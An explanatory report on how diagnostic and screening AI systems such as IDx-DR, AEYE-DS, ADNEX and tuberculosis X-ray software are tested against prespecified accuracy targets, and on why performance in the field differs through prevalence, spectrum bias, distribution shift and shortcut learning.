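# Testing AI accuracy against pre-set targets before deployment, and why field performance differs

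## What accuracy figures mean and how AI systems are tested before use

IDx-DR is a computer program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. On a laboratory dataset, it flagged 97 of every 100 people who had the disease, a sensitivity of 97% (Abràmoff and Lou, 2016, *Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Publicly Available Dataset*). An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 87% in ten American primary care practices (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*).

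Hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use AI systems to sort people, for example to decide who should see a specialist or whose benefit claim an official should check again. Before staff start using such a system, its developer or buyer can test it on new cases against a target, or performance goal, which is a level of accuracy they wrote down before the test. Field performance is how well the system then does in the place where staff use it and with the people they use it on.

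The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" in general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, where test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. For narrower systems such as IDx-DR, researchers can often count the errors person by person, and most of the terms for this come from medicine.

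### Reading a two-by-two table

Researchers score a system against a reference standard, which they treat as the truth. In the IDx-DR clinic trial, this was the judgement of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, where three readers graded each patient's photographs and settled disagreements by majority. By the end of the trial, 819 patients had both a result from the program and a grade from the centre. A "case" was anyone with more than mild retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) or with swelling in the central retina.

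| | Disease, by the reference standard | No disease, by the reference standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Program does not flag | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. In the first column of the table, that is 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system leaves unflagged, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. (The published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model also corrects for the researchers' decision to seek out higher-risk patients partway through.) The predictive values are read across the table. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 173 of 238, or 73%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who don't have the disease,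 here 556 of 581, or 96%.

Doctors and patients mostly want predictive values, which give the probability that a patient does or doesn't have the disease, given the system's result. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. At the time of the test, the doctor knows the result but not who has the disease, so Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider predictive values more relevant in the clinic.

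The table also shows that the differences between laboratory and clinic were mixed. IDx-DR had a specificity of 87.0% on the laboratory images. In the clinics, it missed a larger share of people with disease but was no worse, and perhaps slightly better, at correctly identifying people without it.

The two studies also used different reference standards. For the laboratory set, retinal specialists graded the same flat photographs that the program received. The Wisconsin readers had stereoscopic photographs of a much wider area, and they separately graded scans that measure the thickness of the retina. Of 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, the readers had identified only 6 from the photographs. A different reference standard changes who counts as having the disease, so sensitivity can change even if the program's output does not. When Abràmoff and colleagues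 also counted swelling on the scans as disease, sensitivity was 85.9%.

### The same system where the disease is rarer

Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. If 24% of 1,000 people have the disease, as in the clinic trial, there are 240 cases. A system with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% flags about 209 of them. It also wrongly flags 9% of the other 760 people, or about 68. About 75% of the 277 flags are therefore correct.

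Now suppose that only 5% have the disease. There are 50 cases, of which the system flags about 44, and 950 people without the disease, of whom it wrongly flags about 86. About 34% of the flags are right. The system has not changed at all. In general:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Screening for retinopathy often falls between these two cases. Several studies in the review *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images* had prevalences between 10% and 19%. At those rates, 52% to 69% of this system's flags would be right. Even the 24% prevalence in the IDx-DR trial is probably high for ordinary practice, because 319 of the 819 patients came from an effort to recruit people at higher risk. Of the other 500, 97 (19%) had the disease.

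A system with a low predictive value can still be useful. At 5% prevalence, more than 99% of the people it does not flag are free of disease, and a person flagged wrongly is sent to an eye doctor. The same 34% predictive value seems much worse when a flag can lead to an arrest or a stopped benefit payment.

### Scores, cut-offs and targets

Most systems of this kind first compute a score, often a probability, and flag everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, called the operating threshold. Every figure in a two-by-two table depends on this threshold. Lowering it makes the system flag more people, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

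AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure that doesn't require choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate AUROC with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, and found an AUROC of 0.91.

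AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all of ADNEX's probabilities were divided by 100, its AUROC would still be 0.91, even though every woman would appear to be at almost no risk. AUROC therefore does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. ADNEX ranked the women well but underestimated their risk on average, as there were 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its probabilities.

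Van Calster and colleagues argue that the cut-off should be chosen on medical rather than statistical grounds. For ADNEX, the usual cut-off is a 10% probability of malignancy, at which surgeons would choose a more extensive operation. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from several countries put the reasonable range from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). A popular shortcut is to pick the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, but this treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, and hardly anyone believes they are.

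The same weights allow a rough test of whether the model is worth using. At the 10% cut-off, ADNEX flagged 414 malignant tumours and 164 benign ones. If each correct flag counts as one and each wrong flag as minus one ninth, the total divided by the 894 women is 0.44, a quantity researchers call net benefit. Performing the extensive operation on every woman would score 0.43. On this measure, a model with an AUROC of 0.91 is only slightly better than no model, at least in a group where nearly half the women have cancer.

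"Threshold" can mean a program's cut-off or a study's target, as when people say that a system "met the threshold." The IDx-DR trial had both. The program's cut-off was fixed before the first patient enrolled, and the targets were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. The formal statistical test was less strict, requiring the data to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. A target for sensitivity alone would have been easy to reach, since a program that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%.

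The cut-off and the accuracy target also affect each other. Van Calster and colleagues object to demands such as "at least 90% sensitivity" because, depending on prevalence and specificity, meeting them could require very different cut-offs, and so lead to very different numbers of unnecessary operations for each cancer found. The objection has merit, but a regulator who must approve or reject a product needs some standard to judge it against.

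"Benchmark" is similarly ambiguous. In machine learning, it means a fixed set of test cases with known answers, which researchers use to compare models. Messidor-2, the public set of retinal images in the 2016 laboratory study, is one example. Managers and officials often use the word to mean a pass mark. A model can be scored on a benchmark even if no one has set a pass mark. IDx-DR had to meet pass marks in the clinics, but it was tested there on new patients rather than on a benchmark. Using "benchmark" only for the test set and "target" for the pass mark is clearer.

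### The usual order of tests

Drugs go through numbered phases of trials, and Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) proposed something similar for medical AI in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*. Later authors divide the stages slightly differently. For instance, the review *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* has six, from development to surveillance after deployment. A typical sequence runs as follows.

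| Test | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Held-out data: developers set aside some of their own records and score the model on them | Whether the model learned anything beyond the records it trained on |
| Other sites (external validation): researchers use records from places that supplied no training data | Whether accuracy survives different patients, equipment and habits of record-keeping |
| Silent trial: the system runs on live data while nobody sees or acts on the output | Whether the inputs arrive complete and on time, and how many alerts staff would face |
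| Prospective accuracy trial: researchers enrol new people and check the results against a reference standard and a target | Whether the finished system reaches the target with the intended users and patients |
| Randomised trial: chance decides who gets care with the system and who gets care without it | Whether the output changes decisions, and whether people end up better off |
| Monitoring: staff keep checking the system in use | Whether accuracy lasts as patients, equipment and practice change |

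Tests on held-out data and on other sites' records are usually retrospective, meaning that the records already existed when researchers planned the study. A prospective evaluation uses cases that researchers gather after fixing the system and the analysis plan. Even a prospective evaluation cannot show benefit if the system runs alongside care without influencing any decision, according to the review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*.

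Many products skip most of the sequence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public files on 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed onto the market. The files mentioned a clinical performance study for 505 devices. Of these studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised; the files did not give the design of the other 259. Nearly all the devices (877) came through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not always require testing on patients.

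In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only 3 to a trial whose main outcome was something like death, serious illness or quality of life. Their count is probably too low, because they found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, and Windecker and colleagues had already found 53 prospective or randomised studies in a shorter list of devices. Even if the true number were several times higher, few of these products would have randomised evidence on patients' health.

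### Why the target, the model and the analysis come first

The same test results can produce very different accuracy figures. In one set of patients, at the 10% cut-off, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 95%, a positive predictive value of 72% and a specificity of 64%, and it classified 79% of all the women correctly. Its AUROC was 0.91. A developer who could choose the headline figure after seeing these results would naturally pick 95%. Choosing the figure afterwards can mislead even more when a condition is rare, because at 5% prevalence a system that never flags anybody classifies 95% of people correctly.

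Choosing the cut-off afterwards has a subtler effect, because the cut-off that looks best on one group of patients does so partly by luck, which will not repeat itself with the next group. Choosing a subgroup afterwards creates the same problem. If a system has a true sensitivity of 80% at each of ten hospitals, and each hospital contributes 100 cases, chance alone will scatter the ten measured figures with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the highest will on average be about 86%. If the target is 85% and the developer may name the hospital afterwards, the system "passes" about three times in four.

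The model also has to stay fixed. Developers who adjust a system after seeing its test results have in effect trained it on the test cases, and its score is no longer a good guide to how it will perform on new ones. The manufacturer of IDx-DR paid for the system's trial, and the first author was a director and shareholder of the company, so an outside contractor locked the program and kept the company away from it until the data were final. The researchers registered the trial before it began and finished the analysis plan before analysing the results.

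Journals and readers can check some of this if authors report it. STARD-AI, a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, came out of a consultation with more than 240 people. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) reports 18 new or modified items. Authors who follow *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* say which cut-offs and analyses they specified beforehand and which they explored later. They also give the full cross-tabulation, the intended sample size, the registration number and where to find the protocol. But nothing forces them to have done these things, and in one copy that a research team filled in for a preprint, the lines for sample size, registration and protocol are blank.

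## How a target is chosen before a test

Most studies of diagnostic accuracy set no target. In *Targeted test evaluation*, Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) cite a review of 126 such studies, of which only 12% reported any statistical test of a hypothesis related to their aims and no more than 11% justified their sample size. Without a target, researchers can present almost any result as good enough. Korevaar and colleagues propose that researchers first work out the lowest sensitivity and specificity that would justify using a diagnostic test for a particular purpose.

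The right target depends heavily on what the test is for. A test for ruling out a disease could be useful with a specificity of only 30% if its sensitivity is 99.9%, because it spares 30% of healthy people further testing and misses one sick person in a thousand. An expensive test that replaces a cheap one has to be clearly more accurate, however good its own figures are.

### Working back from a decision

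Korevaar and colleagues illustrate their method with a study of sore throats in children. Group A streptococcus bacteria cause about a third of these infections, and viruses cause the rest. Only the bacterial infections call for antibiotics. Jérémie Cohen and colleagues wanted to know whether doctors could use a scoring rule based on signs and symptoms to decide which children to treat, without a laboratory test.

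Experts had written that any such method should find at least 80% to 90% of bacterial cases, so the researchers set the target for sensitivity at 85%. If 35 of every 100 children have a bacterial infection, that means about 30 correct prescriptions. Doctors were giving antibiotics to at least 60 of every 100 children, and the researchers wanted no more than 40. This left room for 10 wrong prescriptions among the 65 children with viral infections, which is a specificity of about 85%. None of the six rules passed. Five fell short on sensitivity or specificity, and the sixth reached 85% on both, but its margin of error extended below the target.

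The method's main merit is that anyone can follow these steps and dispute them. The inputs are still judgements. If the researchers had limited prescriptions to 35 per 100 children instead of 40, they would have needed a specificity of 92%, and there is no mathematical reason to choose 40 over 35.

### The cost of each error

Decision theory offers a more general way to get from harms to numbers. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, each compared with the right decision for the same person. If a person has a probability q of being a case, flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP. Leaving them unflagged has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Flagging is better when q × C_FN is larger than (1 − q) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

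q > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%.

This gives the operating threshold, but a target for accuracy has to cover a whole group of people. Net benefit, the measure on which the ovarian tumour model ADNEX scored 0.44, does this with the same costs. For n people, with TP correct flags, FP wrong flags and a cut-off of p:

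Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p) equals C_FP ÷ C_FN, so at a cut-off of 5% each wrong flag cancels one nineteenth of a correct one. The same quantity in terms of sensitivity and specificity is:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × p/(1 − p)

A system is worth using only if it scores higher than flagging nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, and higher than flagging everybody. Prevalence has a large effect on whether it does. The table shows two imaginary tests on 1,000 people, where a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The score is the number of correct flags minus one nineteenth of the wrong ones.

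| | 20% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Test A (sensitivity 90%, specificity 60%) | 180 correct flags, 320 wrong; score 163 | 9 correct flags, 396 wrong; score −12 |
| Test B (sensitivity 60%, specificity 98%) | 120 correct flags, 16 wrong; score 119 | 6 correct flags, 20 wrong; score 5 |
| Flag everybody | 200 correct flags, 800 wrong; score 158 | 10 correct flags, 990 wrong; score −42 |

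Test A is the best option where the disease is common, though it is only slightly better than flagging everybody. Where the disease is rare, it does more harm than good, and Test B is worth using. The ranking switches at a prevalence of about 6%. At 20% prevalence, giving up one percentage point of specificity is worthwhile if sensitivity rises by at least 0.2 points. At 1% prevalence, sensitivity has to rise by more than 5 points.

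The hard part is agreeing on how bad each kind of error is. For ADNEX, the cut-offs that clinicians consider reasonable imply that a missed cancer is anywhere from 1.5 to 19 times as bad as an unnecessary extensive operation. The people who choose the ratio may also not be the ones harmed by the errors. A welfare office that considers only its own money will give full weight to a missed overpayment and very little to wrongly stopping a family's benefits. The formula also treats every false alarm as equally bad, but a laboratory that can run 30 tests a day can handle false alarms only up to that limit.

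### Tuberculosis screening

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes accuracy targets for tuberculosis tests to guide manufacturers. In 2014, it asked for a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 70% in a triage test, which helps clinics decide which patients need a laboratory test. Since then, several countries have begun to screen whole communities, where a far smaller share of people have the disease. If a test just meets the 2014 target, 43% of the people it flags will have tuberculosis in a clinic where 20% of patients have it, compared with 3% in a community where 1% of people have it.

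WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) therefore replaced the single target with these:

| Kind of test | Minimum | Optimal |
|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity and high specificity, used alone | 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity |
| High sensitivity, used with another screening test | 90% sensitivity, 60% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 85% specificity |
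| High specificity, used alone | 60% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 70% sensitivity, 98% specificity |

The target figures come from a model with two main requirements. Screening and the diagnostic test that follows should together find at least 60% of the people with tuberculosis, and about 5% of the people sent for the diagnostic test should have the disease. WHO chose 5% because researchers had evaluated the diagnostic tests in groups with about that share of cases. Its example is a program that screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom have tuberculosis, using a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. About 200 go on to diagnostic testing and 12 are diagnosed with tuberculosis, but only 8 of them have it. If fewer of the people referred had tuberculosis, a larger share of the diagnoses would be wrong.

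WHO intends the minimum figures for populations where at least 1% have tuberculosis, and the optimal figures for populations down to 0.25%. At 0.1% prevalence, no test in the model met the requirements. At 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, about 5% of referred people have tuberculosis if specificity is 83%, but only 4.3% do at WHO's slightly more lenient 80%.

A test with the minimum 60% sensitivity does not find enough cases to meet WHO's requirement. WHO accepted 50% detection for it because a simple test costing no more than $2 could reach people whom current programmes do not, and finding half of their cases is better than finding none. WHO set the figures using modelling, a survey of its expert group and public comments, and it calls the criteria "indicative rather than absolute".

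### One target, many cut-offs

These targets specify accuracy but not the operating threshold. Software that reads chest X-rays gives each image a score, and a 2021 WHO toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, helps each screening programme find its own threshold. The accuracy of the same software at the same threshold had varied substantially between places. People with tuberculosis whom health workers find in the community tend to have milder disease than those who come to a clinic, and HIV makes the signs on an X-ray less obvious.

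Software updates can also change the sensitivity at a given cut-off. In preliminary results published by the Stop TB Partnership, a cut-off of 50 gave a sensitivity of 97% with version 6 of the CAD4TB software and 90% with version 7. A programme that updated the software and kept its old cut-off would have missed more cases.

In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) used the program qXR, which gives scores from 0 to 1, to analyse the X-rays of 52,835 people in Uganda. At the manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 0.5, they estimated a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 95%. A cut-off of 0.1 raised sensitivity to 90% and lowered specificity to 84%, roughly meeting WHO's minimum for a high-sensitivity test. It would also mean sending 17% of people for a sputum test, compared with 5% at 0.5.

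The researchers also tried a method close to the cost formula. They looked for the score at which 2% of people would test positive, so that a programme would run 50 sputum tests to find one case. This amounts to treating a missed case as 49 times as bad as an unnecessary test. That score was 0.47 for men under 40 but 0.89 for women aged 40 and over, partly because tuberculosis was more common in men and older people had more X-ray abnormalities from other causes. Separate cut-offs by age and sex found 76.9% of cases, slightly more than the 75.0% found by a single cut-off with the same specificity.

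The 43,886 people who scored below 0.1 did not have a sputum test, so the researchers calculated all of these sensitivities by assuming that 0.1% of this group would have tested positive. If the figure was 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence, then sensitivity at a cut-off of 0.1 was about 75%, far below WHO's minimum.

Chance can also decide whether a system meets a target. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort*, which covered health centres in five countries, reported that version 7 of CAD4TB had a specificity of 70.3% at 90% sensitivity. *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays*, which covered Lesotho and South Africa, reported a specificity of 68.2% at the same sensitivity. The software just met the 2014 target in the first study and just missed it in the second, but the margin of error in each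 was nearly 3 points. Both studies also chose the cut-off from their own results, so neither was a strict test of a finished system.

### Matching the people who do the job now

A developer or user can try to match current staff instead of weighing costs. Médecins Sans Frontières did this when it introduced CAD4TB in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, where radiologists had been referring 35% of screened people for a sputum test. The team ran the software on 641 earlier X-rays to find the score that would refer the same share (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026, *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*). That score was 27, but the team started with a threshold of 25 to catch more cases. They expected staff and patients to accept the software more readily if it did not change the number of referrals.

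Laboratory capacity soon influenced the cut-off more than the radiologists did. The laboratory could take 30 referrals a day, and the team screened up to 87 people a day, so the highest workable referral rate was about 35%. When the software referred 37.5% of people in its first two weeks, the team raised the cut-off to 28. Eight months later they raised it to 32, and fewer than 25% of people were referred. The share of screened people with a positive test also fell, from 4.9% to 4.2%. Some of that drop may be missed cases, but people with low scores and no symptoms gave no sputum, so the number is unknown.

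Equal referral rates do not guarantee equal accuracy, because the software and the radiologists may refer different people. Equal accuracy is also a poor target if the staff perform badly. If they miss 40% of cases, software that matches them will too. A developer can make the comparison easier by choosing inexperienced readers or withholding information that experts would normally have. The comparison is unfair to the software when the human readers also supply the reference standard, because the software can then never appear better than they are. Researchers who want to show that software is about as good as staff must also set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of accuracy they will tolerate.

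### Matching a product already on the market

A company can also use an authorised product as its standard. AEYE-DS, another program that detects diabetic retinopathy, reached the US market in 2022 because the FDA found it substantially equivalent to IDx-DR. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, an entry in an online database of FDA files, reproduces the company's summary of its trial, in which the goals were 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. To pass, the program needed the lower end of each 95% confidence interval, roughly the lowest true value that fits the data, to be above the goal.

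The company did not explain the two numbers in the summary, but they nearly match the lower ends of the confidence intervals in the IDx-DR trial, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* gives as 81.9% and 86.9%. If that is where they came from, AEYE-DS had to be better than the worst that IDx-DR was likely to be. This seems a reasonable standard, but oddly, a smaller IDx-DR trial would probably have made the test easier for later products, because its intervals would have been wider.

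With one photograph of each eye, AEYE-DS detected the disease in 53 of the 57 people who had it, a sensitivity of 93% with a lower limit of 83.3%. It correctly gave negative results for 370 of the 405 people without the disease, a specificity of 91.4% with a lower limit of 88.2%, so it passed. With two photographs of each eye, sensitivity rose to 94.7%, but specificity fell to 88.6% with a lower limit of 85.2%, which missed the goal. The FDA cleared the program for either one or two photographs of each eye.

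The company argued that a few more unnecessary referrals were acceptable in exchange for higher sensitivity, and that most clinics would probably use one photograph anyway. It may be right about the trade-off. With the extra photographs, the program found one more person with the disease and wrongly flagged 11 more people without it, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as an unnecessary visit to an eye doctor. But the company made this argument after seeing the result. If it held that view beforehand, it could have set a lower specificity goal.

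Comparing each product with the one before it can also let standards drift. The maker of IDx-DR obtained clearance for a later version by showing it was equivalent to an earlier one, using data from the original trial, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. Sensitivity was 87.7% and specificity 90.1%, with no sign of decline. But each new version could be slightly worse than the last and still count as equivalent, and developers who reuse the same patients' data many times may end up fitting the program to those patients.

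### Targets that suit the trial or the sponsor

More ambitious targets need larger trials. Suppose a scoring rule for sore throats has a true sensitivity of 92%. Korevaar and colleagues calculate that researchers who want a 90% chance of showing that the sensitivity exceeds 85% need 179 children with bacterial infections, and therefore about 511 children in total. By the same formula, showing that it exceeds 75% would take only 39 children with bacterial infections, or about 112 in total. Trials also need to be larger when the condition is rare. In WHO's toolkit, estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 138 people with tuberculosis. To find them, researchers would need to enrol 690 people at a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, or 27,600 in a community with a prevalence of 0.5%.

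A developer with a limited budget therefore has a reason to lower the target. According to the FDA's summary, the performance thresholds for IDx-DR reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". Enrolment numbers matter for planning a trial, but they should not affect how many missed cases patients are asked to accept. It would be better to keep the target and admit that a small trial may not show whether the system meets it. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a testing framework for medical AI that allows for this by using confidence intervals to give a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

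A company that proposes its own pass mark has usually seen how its program performed on earlier data, so it can choose a figure it expects to beat. A regulator can resist this because it sees many products and can hold later ones to a higher standard. The standard for retinal software did rise: IDx-DR had to beat 75% and 77.5%, and AEYE-DS later had to beat 82% and 87%. Outside medicine, a buyer can write an accuracy figure into a contract, as police have done for gunshot detection.

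### What to write down besides the number

A target of "90% sensitivity" is incomplete if the developer can still choose the patients. The plan also has to describe who will take part, where, and how common the condition is among them. AEYE-DS had a higher sensitivity than IDx-DR and a similar or higher specificity, but its positive predictive value with one photograph per eye was 60%, compared with 73% for IDx-DR. The main reason is that about 12% of the people in its trial had the disease, half the share in the IDx-DR trial. IDx-DR would therefore have been more likely to meet a target based only on positive predictive value, even though it was less sensitive.

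The plan also has to name the reference standard. WHO prefers laboratory evidence of tuberculosis bacteria, but many healthy people and many children cannot cough up sputum. For these groups, WHO allows a standard that combines laboratory results with doctors' findings.

Researchers also need a rule for how to count unreadable cases. In the AEYE-DS trial, operators who had never photographed an eye could submit images up to six times before the program gave a final result of "insufficient quality". In the IDx-DR trial, 33 of the 892 people who completed all procedures had no usable result from the program, and the reading centre could not grade another 40. The researchers left all 73 out of the main accuracy figures. This choice favours the program because, according to IDx-DR's warnings, a patient whose images it cannot read may have sight-threatening retinopathy. *The Estimand Framework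 in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* sets out ways to decide beforehand how to treat events that disrupt a study.

Such decisions can determine the result. AEYE-DS missed 4 of 57 people with the disease. By the same method of calculation, a fifth miss would have reduced the lower limit of the confidence interval to about 81%, and the trial would have failed. Adding one person with retinopathy but no readable image, and counting that person as a miss, would have had the same effect.

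Each subgroup that the system has to work for needs its own target and enough cases to test against it. AEYE Health reported no significant effects of sex, race, age or several other factors on accuracy, but this is weak evidence because there were only 57 cases in total. If the program had found 18 of 20 cases in some subgroup, its true sensitivity there could plausibly have been anywhere from 70% to 97%. According to WHO's toolkit, a programme that wants separate cut-offs for people with and without HIV, and aims for 70% sensitivity, needs 323 people with tuberculosis and 323 without it in each group.

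Overall performance figures can hide large differences between groups. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tested a model on the records of 99,492 hospital patients with diabetes, its AUROC differed by 0.26 between subgroups. Public bodies can also set targets for fairness between groups, as Amsterdam did for a welfare system.

Finally, the plan should state what happens if the system fails the test. The developer might abandon the system, limit it to the uses for which it passed, or change it and test it again on new people. It also helps to name who will decide, because the sponsor will usually have an argument for going ahead after a narrow miss.

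### Legal duties to test

The European Union's AI Act will make advance targets compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many that police and welfare offices use. Under Article 9, before a system goes on the market or into service, its provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". The Act sets no figures, so providers have to choose and defend their own.

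This duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed it when it took effect on 27 July 2026, shortly before the original August deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The deadlines were moved partly because companies needed technical standards to turn the legal requirements into concrete procedures.

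The White House Office of Management and Budget told US federal agencies in April 2025 to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it. Its memorandum M-25-21 covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model must test it in other ways, such as by sending it queries and checking the answers. The memorandum sets no minimum accuracy, and it does not bind the cities and states that run most American police forces.

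The FDA's rule for retinal software is more detailed but also sets no minimum accuracy. A manufacturer must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values with confidence intervals, test the device under the conditions in which clinics will use it, and measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. It must also test whether its training programme works. Bellibatlu and colleagues find that the main reporting guidelines for medical AI trials likewise list what researchers must disclose but set no numerical target that a system has to reach.

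## Theory: why accuracy measured in one place may fall in another

A system's error rate is an average over the people it meets. Let x be what the system receives about a person (such as an X-ray), y the truth about that person, and f(x) the system's answer. Then:

Expected error = Σ P(x, y) × L(f(x), y)

P(x, y) is the share of people with each combination of input x and truth y. L is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the sum covers every combination. The developer fixes f, but P(x, y) depends on the place, so an unchanged system can have a different error rate somewhere else. Researchers call a difference in P(x, y) between two settings "distribution shift".

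### Inputs, outcome rates and the relation between them

P(x, y) equals P(x) × P(y | x), the share of people with a given input times the chance of disease given that input. It also equals P(y) × P(x | y), the share of people with (or without) the disease times the chance that such a person has that input. Any of these four factors can change.

A hypothetical program flags everyone with a shadow on their chest X-ray as a possible case of tuberculosis (TB). The table shows 1,000 people at the site that tested it and at three other clinics.

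| | People with a shadow (of whom have TB) | People without a shadow (of whom have TB) | Error rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test site | 300 (180) | 700 (20) | 14% | 90% | 85% | 60% |
| Clinic with more shadows | 650 (390) | 350 (10) | 27% | 97.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Clinic with less TB | 180 (36) | 820 (4) | 15% | 90% | 85% | 20% |
| Clinic where shadows mean less | 300 (120) | 700 (80) | 26% | 60% | 77.5% | 40% |

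At the clinic with more shadows, only the inputs have changed (covariate shift), perhaps because local doctors refer only people with a long-lasting cough. People with a shadow still have a 60% chance of TB, so the positive predictive value is unchanged. But the program is wrong about 40% of people with shadows and only 3% of those without, so having more shadows nearly doubles the error rate.

At the clinic with less TB, only the share of patients with the disease has changed, which is called label shift or prevalence shift. As in the earlier retinopathy example, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because X-rays of sick people and of healthy people look as they did before. The error rate barely changes, but four in five flagged patients now don't have TB.

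At the last clinic, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed (concept shift). Many patients might have HIV, which makes TB harder to see, while others have scars from old infections. Every measure gets worse, but staff could not detect the problem by counting shadows or cases, because both numbers are the same as at the test site.

### Severe cases are easier to find

Sensitivity is an average over everyone with the disease. Suppose a program finds 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. If 80% of the cases in the test set are severe, its sensitivity is 88%. In a community where only 20% of cases are severe, it is 67%. This difference, caused by the mix of cases, is called spectrum bias. It affects specificity too, because healthy volunteers are easier to correctly identify as disease-free than people with another lung disease.

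Spectrum bias makes it risky to assume that sensitivity will hold when prevalence changes. Prevalence and the severity of cases often change together, as when TB programmes move from clinics to whole communities and find fewer and milder cases. Spectrum bias can also raise a system's measured accuracy. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, note that a model could score higher at an outside site than at its original site if a doctor at the outside site had picked clear examples for the test.

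### Shortcut learning

A model trained to predict a disease will use whatever predicts it in the training data. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines shortcut learning as reliance on an easily available cue that does not represent the intended medical relation. This reliance fails when the cue is removed, reversed or taken elsewhere. In the terms of *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), a feature is core if its distribution among people with a given outcome stays the same across settings, and spurious if it changes.

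Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospitals. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Much of the network's 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scores 0.861. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as within either of the hospitals whose images it was trained on, and the pooled score overstated how well it recognised pneumonia.

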